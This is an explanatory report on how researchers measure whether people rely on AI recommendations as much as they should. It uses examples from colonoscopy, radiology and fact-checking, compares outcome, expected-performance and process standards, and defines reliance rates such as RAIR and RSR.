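# Measuring whether people rely on AI recommendations as much as they should

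## What does it mean to rely on an AI recommendation?

Relying on an AI recommendation means following it when making a decision. The recommendation might be a diagnosis suggested to a doctor, a risk score shown to a judge, or a verdict shown to a fact-checker. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have long counted how often people follow such recommendations. It is harder to measure how often following them was sensible, given what the person could have known at the time. Finding out whether people rely on AI as much as they should requires comparing the two, starting from records of individual decisions.

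### One decision and its record

An endoscopist who finds a small growth during a colonoscopy has to judge by eye whether it is an adenoma, a kind that can turn into cancer. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) studied this judgement with 21 endoscopists and 504 video clips, each showing one growth from a real examination. In the first session the AI software only drew a green box around the growth, and the endoscopist gave a diagnosis and a level of confidence. At least two weeks later the same endoscopist diagnosed the growth again from the same clip, but this time the software also displayed its own diagnosis, "adenoma" or "non-adenoma".

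A decision episode is one such case, decided by a person who could see an AI recommendation. A complete record of an episode has six parts.

| What the record holds | In the colonoscopy experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Case information | The video clip of the lesion |
| First judgement | Diagnosis and confidence without the AI's diagnosis |
| Recommendation | The AI's diagnosis, and the endoscopist's reading of it |
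| Final decision | Diagnosis and confidence with the AI's diagnosis in view |
| Reference answer | Histology, the laboratory examination of the tissue |
| Time taken | Time from the start of the clip to the first decision |

In a study by Reverberi and colleagues, the software's diagnosis could change from frame to frame, so the researchers asked the endoscopists what they took it to be. Their readings matched an automatic reading of the same display in 81 percent of cases, and in 94 percent when the researchers excluded readings of "uncertain". If the researchers had logged only the software's output, they would sometimes have recorded a doctor as rejecting advice that the doctor never saw as advice.

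The final decision can also have two parts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists assigned each breast image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and separately chose how to manage the patient. Looking at the categories alone would have missed most of the AI's influence. When trainees categorised an image correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate 19.4 percent of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3 percent of evaluations.

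Time is the entry most open to misreading, because a long episode is poor evidence that the person was careful. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes Collab-CXR, a dataset of probability estimates that 227 radiologists made on 324 chest X-rays, some with AI assistance and some without. On average, the radiologists took longer with the AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) attributes this to the recorded time, which included reviewing the AI's output and entering answers as well as reasoning about the image.

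### Reliance and trust

The record contains only what people did, not whether they trusted the AI. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows the usual practice in human factors of treating trust as an attitude toward an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a behavioural choice. Either can occur without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risk, none of which requires thinking well of it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's fabrications, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but used them less, partly because of the social burden of asking a person. The interviews show that this pattern occurs,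 but not how common it is.

A trust questionnaire only partly predicted how often people used an AI's predictions in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Each of 208 crowdworkers saw eight factual claims with an AI verdict on each, and half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. Afterwards they rated ten statements about the system, such as whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. The ratings correlated with how often people had used the predictions (r = .425), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation between people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, renames the trust score "subjective reliance", on the view that the statements measure a person's willingness to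 depend on the system.

The 18 percent figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, eight decisions are a noisy measure of a person's habits, and that noise lowers the correlation, so the true link could be stronger. Second, the reported correlations conflict. The participants were in three groups that saw different kinds of explanation, and both versions of the study report a *negative* correlation within every group (−.35, −.17 and −.35). Three negative correlations can combine into a clearly positive one only if the groups differ a great deal on both measures, and these groups barely differed. Average scores ranged from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and use of the AI's predictions ranged from 52 to 58 percent. Either the overall correlation or the group correlations almost certainly have the wrong sign, and neither version explains the conflict. Ignoring the signs, the group correlations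 would put the explained share between about 3 and 12 percent.

The exact correlation is uncertain, but every estimate is small. Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether people relied on the AI when it was right. The same participants used 73 percent of the correct predictions and 36 percent of the incorrect ones, and a single score for a person's attitude to the whole system cannot capture that difference. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires and tests for AI users, also concludes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement.

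### Where the idea came from

The basic experimental design is older than modern AI. In the 1990s psychologists began to study judge-advisor systems, in which one person, the judge, has sole authority over a decision and another, the advisor, can only offer an opinion. Judges tend to give their own first opinion too much weight, especially on easy tasks. On hard tasks, they can instead rely too much on the advisor. Researchers can replace the advisor with software with almost no change to the design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which asked participants for a judgement, showed them the AI's advice, then let them revise their judgement.

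A second line of work came from engineering. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse and disuse. Misuse meant relying on a machine when one shouldn't, and disuse meant neglecting one that would have helped. These categories made too little reliance as much of a failure as too much. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See gave the field the idea of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Their standard applied to an attitude, and later researchers extended the idea of a right amount to behaviour.

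Two well-known biases correspond to the two failures. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, where they separated errors of commission (acting on a wrong prompt) from errors of omission (missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm). In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would never respond that way. This is a strong reason to record what people do rather than what they report about themselves.

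Researchers have since found the bias in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. These effects are large, but the system was simulated and was wrong on 30 percent of the cases in the main set.

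People can also rely too little on algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than they do. Other experimenters have found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's, which they call "algorithm appreciation", so neither bias is universal. A count of accepted recommendations is not enough to diagnose either bias, because a doctor who overrules a system nine times in ten may be right to do so if the system is bad.

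### Agreement without reliance

The share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation is a tempting but flawed measure of reliance, because two competent judges of the same case will often agree without either influencing the other. Suppose an endoscopist is right about 77 percent of lesions and the software is right about 85 percent, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 0.77 × 0.85 of cases and both wrong in 0.23 × 0.15, so they will agree in 69 percent of cases even if the software has no influence on the endoscopist.

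In practice the overlap is larger, since people and software tend to find the same cases easy. In the colonoscopy experiment, endoscopists read a definite diagnosis from the AI's display 9,086 times. Reverberi and colleagues report 1,524 cases in which the endoscopist had made a different diagnosis in the first session. Even allowing for the few lesions on which endoscopists were undecided at first, these counts imply that they had reached the AI's diagnosis weeks before seeing it in over 80 percent of cases.

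This is why researchers want the first judgement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers must measure performance before and after the advice to separate reliance from what would have happened anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes from its reliance measures every case in which the person's first answer already matches the advice. When the endoscopists initially disagreed with the AI, they ended up with its diagnosis about 69 percent of the time. That figure was 28 percent when they rated the AI's confidence very low and 89 percent when they rated it very high. Some of those changes would presumably have happened on a second viewing without an AI diagnosis, but the experiment had no such viewing for comparison.

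Much of the evidence lacks this baseline. Warren and colleagues did not ask participants for a first judgement, so their 73 percent includes both people whom the AI persuaded and people who would have reached the same verdict from the evidence on the screen. The mammography figures compare radiologists' readings after right and wrong suggestions, but neither figure measures unaided readings. The radiologists would have made some of the errors that followed wrong suggestions without the AI.

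People can also rely on an AI's recommendation when they already agree with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they already agree with its conclusion. For example, an endoscopist may stop looking a few seconds sooner if the AI confirms their first diagnosis. Comparing the first and final diagnoses won't reveal this reliance, because the diagnosis didn't change.

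### Too much, too little, and better together

Over-reliance is following the AI more than is warranted, and under-reliance is following it less than is warranted. Many researchers use the terms more narrowly, to mean accepting incorrect recommendations and rejecting correct ones. Reliance in this narrow sense is easy to count, and it is judged by outcomes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) instead judges the person's strategy, and considers accepting a recommendation appropriate when one should *expect* the AI to do better than the person. The two approaches can classify the same decision differently, because a recommendation that was reasonable to accept can turn out to be wrong.

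Both terms describe how a person behaves, while complementary performance describes a result, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a more demanding benchmark, the best performance possible from combining the information in the human's and the AI's predictions.

Whether a human–AI team outperforms both the human and the AI can depend on how undecided answers are counted. Reverberi and colleagues write that their teams outperformed both endoscopists and AI alone. The endoscopists were right in 76.8 percent of cases without the AI's diagnosis and 80.2 percent with it, counting "uncertain" as an error. If the AI's undecided outputs also count as errors, it scores 72.9 percent based on the endoscopists' readings of the display, or 79.3 percent based on the automatic reading. The team does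 better in both cases, but by less than a point in the second. If undecided answers are excluded for both, the AI does better, with 84.9 percent against about 82 percent for the assisted endoscopists. The gain over unaided endoscopists is solid, but whether the team improves on the AI depends on what one thinks a doctor should do when the screen shows no clear answer.

These totals also don't measure whether the endoscopists followed the AI in the right cases. The endoscopists were influenced more by correct advice, which multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, than by wrong advice, which multiplied those odds by 0.54. They still accepted some wrong advice, and experienced endoscopists were more likely than novices to accept an incorrect "adenoma" label from the AI. This would usually count as over-reliance, but Reverberi and colleagues interpret it as clinical prudence, a preference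 for false alarms over missed adenomas.

The accepted-incorrect rate, the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, can't show which interpretation is right. That requires comparing what the endoscopists did (observed reliance) with following the AI when, given the information they had, they could expect a better result from doing so (warranted reliance).

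## When is following a recommendation warranted?

An emergency doctor suspects a fracture in an X-ray of an injured wrist, but an AI tool reports no fracture. The tool is correct on about 95 percent of such X-rays and the doctor on about 80 percent, so the doctor accepts the tool's answer and sends the patient home. A week later, a scan shows that the wrist was broken. Whether the doctor relied on the tool too much depends on the standard we apply.

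Under the outcome standard, the doctor over-relied because the recommendation was incorrect. Under the expected-performance standard, following the tool was reasonable, though it turned out badly, because the tool was more likely to be right than the doctor. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, calls the first outcome-graded reliance and the second strategy-graded reliance. Under a process standard, the doctor must follow the hospital's rules for reviewing the case, for instance by examining both views of the wrist and writing down a reading before seeing the tool's. A doctor who did so has met the standard, whatever the scan later shows.

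### One X-ray, three standards

When the doctor and the tool disagree, an overall accuracy of 95 percent is not enough alone to determine what to do. Suppose half of the wrists are broken, the doctor and the tool are each as accurate on broken wrists as on sound ones, and their errors are independent. Then 1,000 X-rays divide as follows.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor right | 760 | 40 |
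| Doctor wrong | 190 | 10 |

The doctor and the tool disagree on 230 X-rays, and the tool is right about 190 of them, or 83 percent. If all errors are equally bad, the doctor does better by following the tool in every disagreement, which gains 190 right answers and loses 40.

Now take the wrist that turned out to be broken, and suppose that four doctors handle it differently.

| What the doctor did | Outcome standard | Expected-performance standard | Process standard |
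| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the X-ray, suspected a fracture, followed the tool | Over-reliance | Warranted | Met |
| Read the X-ray, suspected a fracture, overruled the tool with no particular reason to doubt it | Correct | Under-reliance | Met |
| Noticed a splint in the image, knew that the tool does badly with splints, overruled it | Correct | Warranted | Met |
| Accepted the tool's answer without opening the X-ray | Over-reliance | Depends on the cost of looking | Not met |

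If the wrist had been sound, every verdict in the outcome column would reverse, although none of the doctors would have known or done anything different. Fok and Weld object to the outcome standard for this reason. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, for both of which the AI predicts repayment. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, a loan officer who followed the AI both times was right to do so once and wrong once, despite having no way to tell the cases apart. They also imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time using an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even when that answer turns out to be wrong.

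The process standard separates the doctor who never opened the X-ray from the others. Requiring doctors to look can help even when the tool is more accurate than they are, because a doctor who never looks cannot catch any of the tool's 50 errors. Fok and Weld point out that a person who defers to the AI purely on its past record can never make the team better than the AI alone.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) cites Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems with an awareness that people tend towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". This duty falls on providers and doesn't specify what a doctor should do with a particular X-ray. A hospital that wants a process standard has to write its own rules, which may be bad. Even if the rules are good, a doctor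 can comply by opening both views and typing in a reading without giving either much thought.

### The case for judging by outcomes

The outcome standard is easy to apply because an auditor needs only the recommendation, the decision and the reference answer. Two auditors with the same records will reach the same count, without estimating anyone's chances of being right. The expected-performance standard leaves more room for excuses, because almost anyone who accepted a wrong recommendation can say afterwards that they had good reason to expect it to be right.

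Outcomes are also a fair test of reliance when people can check the answer themselves. Fok and Weld describe an AI that reports whether a maze has a way through and highlights the path it has found. Tracing the path is far quicker than solving the maze, and it shows whether the path works. Someone who accepts a path that runs through a wall has over-relied by the expected-performance standard too, because a brief look would have exposed the error. The check can't show that a maze has no way through, since a bad path doesn't rule out a good one.

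In most medical and court decisions, unlike in mazes, people cannot verify a recommendation by inspecting it. A judge cannot confirm from a risk score that a defendant will commit another crime. Under the outcome standard, good and bad luck do not cancel out over many cases. The doctor who follows the tool in every disagreement accepts all 50 of its errors per 1,000 X-rays, and the standard counts each one as over-reliance. Yet no other rule based on the two readings alone would produce fewer errors.

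The outcome standard can even make under-reliance look like over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* discusses experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the AI too little. But when researchers counted the errors, they found that most of the loss came from accepting incorrect recommendations, which they called over-reliance.

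The wrist example can reproduce this contradiction. Suppose that the doctor follows the tool in nine out of ten disagreements, whether or not it is right. The doctor then rejects 19 correct recommendations, accepts 36 incorrect ones, and makes another 10 errors when both readings are wrong. Of these 65 errors, 46 come from accepting a wrong recommendation. This looks like over-reliance, but the doctor would have made only 50 errors by following the tool every time. A doctor who cannot tell when the tool is wrong would therefore improve by relying on it more. The doctor could do better still by learning to recognise the 40 X-rays on which the tool is wrong and the doctor's own reading is right.

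Hunter and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone. The comparison is with the person's unaided answer, so the 10 X-rays that both the doctor and the tool misread no longer count against the doctor. The other 40 still count, even though the doctor had no way of picking them out.

The outcome counts are still useful. A hospital should want to know that its doctors accepted 46 wrong recommendations. But to call those acceptances unwarranted, it also needs to estimate how many the doctors could have avoided with the information they had.

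That estimate is the hard part of the expected-performance standard. Fok and Weld acknowledge that people who misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's may do worse by acting on their expectations. A doctor who wrongly believes that the tool is useless will feel justified in overriding it. So whether following the tool is warranted should depend on what the available evidence supported expecting, whatever the doctor believed. Researchers can make this precise by comparing people with an idealised decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly.

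### What the better choice depends on

Whether it is better to follow the AI can change from day to day or from doctor to doctor, even if the image and the recommendation stay the same.

Whether following a recommendation is warranted depends most obviously on what the person knows. A doctor who knows only the tool's past record can either always defer to it or never defer to it, but one who also knows where the tool fails can do better by overriding it there. Fok and Weld compare this to photographers who usually leave a camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, which they know it handles badly. The recommendation itself can also help the doctor decide whether to follow it. If a tool almost never reports a fracture that isn't there, a doctor can accept its positive findings and scrutinize only its negative ones. Fok and Weld think the AI's explanation rarely adds much unless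 it helps the person verify the answer.

The past record also has to come from a population and setting similar to the one where the system is used. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that organisations often cannot rely on vendors' performance figures, because developers usually build their models for a different population or setting. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers evaluated it, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. A doctor who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have been making a mistake. But if the hospital had never tested the model on its own patients, the doctor had little reason to know that, and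 the hospital was mainly at fault.

Whether someone should follow a recommendation depends as much on their skill as on the information they have. Suppose that a senior radiologist reads 98 percent of wrist X-rays correctly. Under the same assumptions as before, the radiologist and the tool will disagree on 68 of 1,000 X-rays, and the radiologist will be right in 49 of those. So if both doctors disagree with the tool about the same X-ray, the emergency doctor should usually follow the tool and the radiologist should usually overrule it.

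Hunter and colleagues' definition depends on what this particular person would have done alone. An auditor seldom has enough graded decisions to estimate one doctor's accuracy, so the practical substitute is a typical colleague. But if the typical colleague is right 80 percent of the time, the senior radiologist's sensible overrides will look like under-reliance. A hospital may still reasonably prefer this substitute if it wants to hold its staff to a fixed level of competence. A purely personal standard becomes more lenient as a doctor's skills decline, because the worse the doctor gets, the more often deferring to the tool is the better choice.

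Whether the doctor was right to accept the tool's answer without opening the X-ray also depends on how much time checking takes for each error it catches. Suppose a careful look takes five minutes and would catch 30 of the tool's 50 errors per 1,000 X-rays without introducing new ones. Checking every X-ray would then take nearly three hours of a doctor's time per error caught. Suppose also that the tool marks 200 of the X-rays as uncertain, and that these include 24 of the 30 catchable errors. Checking those 200 would take about 42 minutes per error caught, while checking the other 800 would take about 11 hours. A hospital could sensibly require doctors to check the X-rays marked uncertain but not the rest.

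Statistics cannot determine how much time is worth spending to avoid an error. Hunter and colleagues argue that the organisation has to specify what counts as a more effective solution, including how much accuracy it would give up for speed. They admit that this threshold is subjective and that organisations often cannot set it in advance. But without at least a rough threshold, nobody can say whether an organisation's staff check AI recommendations too little.

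Finally, some errors are worse than others. Suppose that sending a patient home with a broken wrist is ten times as bad as splinting an uninjured one. If the chance of a fracture is *p* and an unnecessary splint counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 10*p* from sending the patient home and 1 − *p* from splinting. Splinting is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. When the doctor suspects a fracture and the tool reports none, the chance of a fracture is 40 in 230, or 17 percent, so the doctor should splint the wrist even though the tool is probably right.

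The doctor who sent the patient home was warranted in following the tool if all errors count equally, but not if they are weighted this way, and one could have known that before anyone saw the scan. The experienced endoscopists who accepted incorrect "adenoma" labels may have been weighting errors similarly, but one can't tell whether they went too far without a figure for how much worse it is to miss an adenoma than to accept a false "adenoma" label.

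The consequences of errors also determine how much a wrong choice matters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance for treating all inappropriate reliance alike. Choosing whichever of the person and the AI is less likely to be right loses very little on average when their chances are close, but much more when their chances are far apart.

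### How far a better model can shift the answer

In the wrist example, the tool is somewhat better than the doctor, but on some tasks the difference is now much larger. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system asks for information about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the main results.

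| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 304 complex cases, physicians using textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| The same complex cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Even without assuming that errors were independent, these averages limit how often the physician could have been right, relative to the AI, when they disagreed. Suppose the physicians and the AI faced equally difficult cases. Out of 100 complex cases, the AI was wrong in 17, so a physician with references could have been right while the AI was wrong in at most 17. Even then, the AI would have been right and the physician wrong in 64. So among cases where only one of them was right, the AI was right at least 3.8 times as often as the physician. The same calculation for the emergency cases gives at least 2.65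 times as often.

On cases like these, a general physician working alone should expect to do better by following the AI when they disagree, unless there is a specific reason to think the AI is wrong. Habitually trusting their own judgement first would lead to more mistakes here, though it might be reasonable for the senior radiologist with the wrist tool.

The advantage also depends on which model is running. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), tested a range of models on the 304 complex cases. Without Microsoft's additional system, OpenAI's GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3 percent correctly and its later o3 model 78.6 percent. On average accuracy alone, a specialist who could solve 60 percent of these cases should have preferred their own diagnosis to GPT-4o's, but o3's to their own. If a hospital's supplier replaced GPT-4o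 with o3 overnight, overrides that had been sensible for this specialist would become under-reliance. Doctors might not notice for months, because their sense of the tool would come mostly from the old model. An auditor who pools records from before and after such a change will judge some decisions against the wrong accuracy rate, so each record should include the model version.

The Microsoft figures are strong evidence about the simulated cases but weaker evidence about what a doctor should do on a ward. The physicians in the comparison worked alone. EconoTimes notes that the study did not include specialist teams, and a hospital would normally want specialists on cases this difficult. An AI that far outperforms a lone generalist may have a much smaller advantage over the people who would make the decision.

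The simulation also made information easier to obtain than it is in real practice. The physician or AI started with a short summary and put questions to a "gatekeeper", a language model with access to the full case file. If they asked for a test that was not in the file, the gatekeeper generated a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of its responses. The reviewers flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis, so leaked answers probably don't explain the AI's score. But the gatekeeper answered in clinical language and gave examination findings on request, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and a real doctor may fail to feel a swelling.

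The complex cases came from published reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with an established final diagnosis. In ordinary practice, many patients have nothing seriously wrong, and some never receive a firm diagnosis. A system excellent at identifying a rare disease when one is present might still raise too many alarms among such patients, and its accuracy on the published cases can't rule that out. The simulation also didn't measure whether patients would have received better treatment or recovered more often.

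*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested an OpenAI reasoning model partly on real emergency cases, grading its diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. The use of real cases makes it less likely that the advantage is a product of artificial ones. However, doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care.

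Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study should give a better idea of how often each is right about real patients. But because the physicians will work independently, it cannot show how often they would follow the AI's diagnosis if they saw it.

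## Which rates describe observed reliance, and what does each one count?

A complete record of a decision episode includes the person's first judgement, the AI's recommendation and the final decision. Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight kinds of episode. The usual rates count the episodes of some kinds and divide by the number in a larger group of kinds. Rates with similar names often have different denominators, so the rate of accepting wrong advice can be 2 percent or 38 percent for the same records.

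### Eight kinds of episode

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* compares the three main views on how to label the eight kinds of case. In the codes below, the three digits show whether the first judgement, the recommendation and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0).

| Code | First judgement | AI | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
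| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
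| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the first judgement. It counts as over-reliance both a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one (100) and a doctor who had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer (000).

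Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the appropriateness view to distinguish between these two doctors. They count only episodes in which the person's first judgement differed from the recommendation, because agreement from the start is poor evidence of reliance. They also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a person starts with the same answer as the AI and then abandons it.

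*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dominance view to measure how much an AI system sways human judgement, for better (which it calls algorithm appreciation) or for worse (automation bias). The view labels all eight kinds, but its terms are easy to misread. "Over-reliance" here means only that the person gave up their own answer for the AI's, so it can be beneficial.

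All three views assume there are only two possible answers. With three or more, the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, and the person can reject a wrong recommendation but choose another wrong answer.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty of the 22 asked participants for a first judgement, so at least eight of the ten traditional-view studies collected one but did not use it to label episodes. Twenty studies relied mainly on lay participants, usually crowdworkers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. The typical published rate therefore describes people with no particular training in the task, and there is little reason to expect the same rate among doctors or judges.

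### From counts to rates

The emergency doctor with the wrist X-rays illustrates the formulas. This doctor follows the tool in nine out of ten disagreements, whether or not the tool is right. Here n₀₁₁ is the number of episodes with code 011, and likewise for the other codes. For 1,000 X-rays, the counts are n₁₁₁ = 760, n₀₀₀ = 10, n₀₁₁ = 171, n₀₁₀ = 19, n₁₀₀ = 36 and n₁₀₁ = 4. The other two codes do not occur. *N* is the total number of episodes, and *D* is the number of initial disagreements, n₀₁₀ + n₀₁₁ + n₁₀₀ + n₁₀₁, which is 230.

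| Rate | Formula | Wrist doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement fraction | (n₀₀₀ + n₀₁₁ + n₁₀₀ + n₁₁₁) / *N* | 977 / 1,000 = 98% |
| Switch fraction | (n₀₁₁ + n₁₀₀) / *D* | 207 / 230 = 90% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | (n₀₁₁ + n₁₀₁) / *D* | 175 / 230 = 76% |
| Accepted-incorrect rate | (n₀₀₀ + n₁₀₀) / (n₀₀₀ + n₀₀₁ + n₁₀₀ + n₁₀₁) | 46 / 50 = 92% |
| Rejected-correct rate | (n₀₁₀ + n₁₁₀) / (n₀₁₀ + n₀₁₁ + n₁₁₀ + n₁₁₁) | 19 / 950 = 2% |
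| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | n₀₁₁ / (n₀₁₀ + n₀₁₁) | 171 / 190 = 90% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | n₁₀₁ / (n₁₀₀ + n₁₀₁) | 4 / 40 = 10% |

The agreement fraction is high mainly because the doctor and the tool had already reached the same answer on 770 X-rays. The switch fraction excludes those and is the share of the remaining X-rays on which the doctor changed to the tool's answer. It counts switches that correct an error the same as switches that introduce one.

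Accuracy after initial disagreement takes into account whether the person or the AI was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overrate their own competence, reports it alongside the agreement fraction, the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR. Used alone, it doesn't show which kind of mistake people make, because it is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how often the AI is right when the two disagree. The wrist tool is right in 190 of 230 disagreements, so a doctor who always followed it would score 83 percent and one who never followed it would score 17 percent.

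RAIR and RSR measure the two mistakes separately. RAIR covers the cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the advice was correct, and is the share in which the doctor switched to the correct answer. RSR covers the cases where the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong, and is the share in which the doctor kept the correct answer. In this example, the accepted-incorrect rate (92 percent) is close to 1 − RSR (90 percent), but it also includes the ten X-rays that the doctor and the tool both misread from the start.

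For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which comes from the older judge-advisor experiments:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 30 percent. The radiologist has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25. The weight is undefined if the first answer equals the advice. If the question has only two answers, the weight is 1 for a switch and 0 for a refusal, so its average over the initial disagreements is the switch fraction.

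Two published accounts of this formula contain errors. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give our radiologist a weight of 4. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, print it correctly but interpret a negative weight as a sign that the person discarded the advice, although the vertical bars make a negative weight impossible. A radiologist who reacted against the AI by moving from 20 down to 10 percent would also score 0.25, rather than the −0.25 that the formula would give without the bars. In both versions, the weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was good.

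### Why RAIR and RSR have to be read together

The wrist doctor's RAIR of 90 percent and RSR of 10 percent add up to 100 percent because the doctor follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. Anyone who follows the AI in a fraction *s* of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, has an RAIR of *s* and an RSR of 1 − *s*. The sum exceeds 100 percent only if correct advice changes the person's mind more often than incorrect advice does. A high RAIR alone may therefore mean only that the person switches often, and a high RSR alone that they rarely switch.

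In their own experiment, for example, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's answer for each and could then change their classification. The AI was normally about 86 percent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half. One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced it.

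| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% |

In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's verdict switched to it in 29.6 percent of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 28.1 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. They mostly kept their first answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. This suggests that they could not reliably recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the RSR of 71.9 percent that they were largely able to.

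The highlighted words raised RAIR by 9 points (p = 0.05) and lowered RSR by 2, a change well within chance. These explanations may have helped people tell good advice from bad, or they may just have made the AI more persuasive. The relevant measure is the sum of the two rates, which rose by about 7 points. Each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so if they are independent, the standard error of that rise is about 6. That is too uncertain to rule out greater persuasiveness. Schemmer and colleagues do rule it out, arguing that if people had simply been switching more often, RSR would have fallen significantly too.

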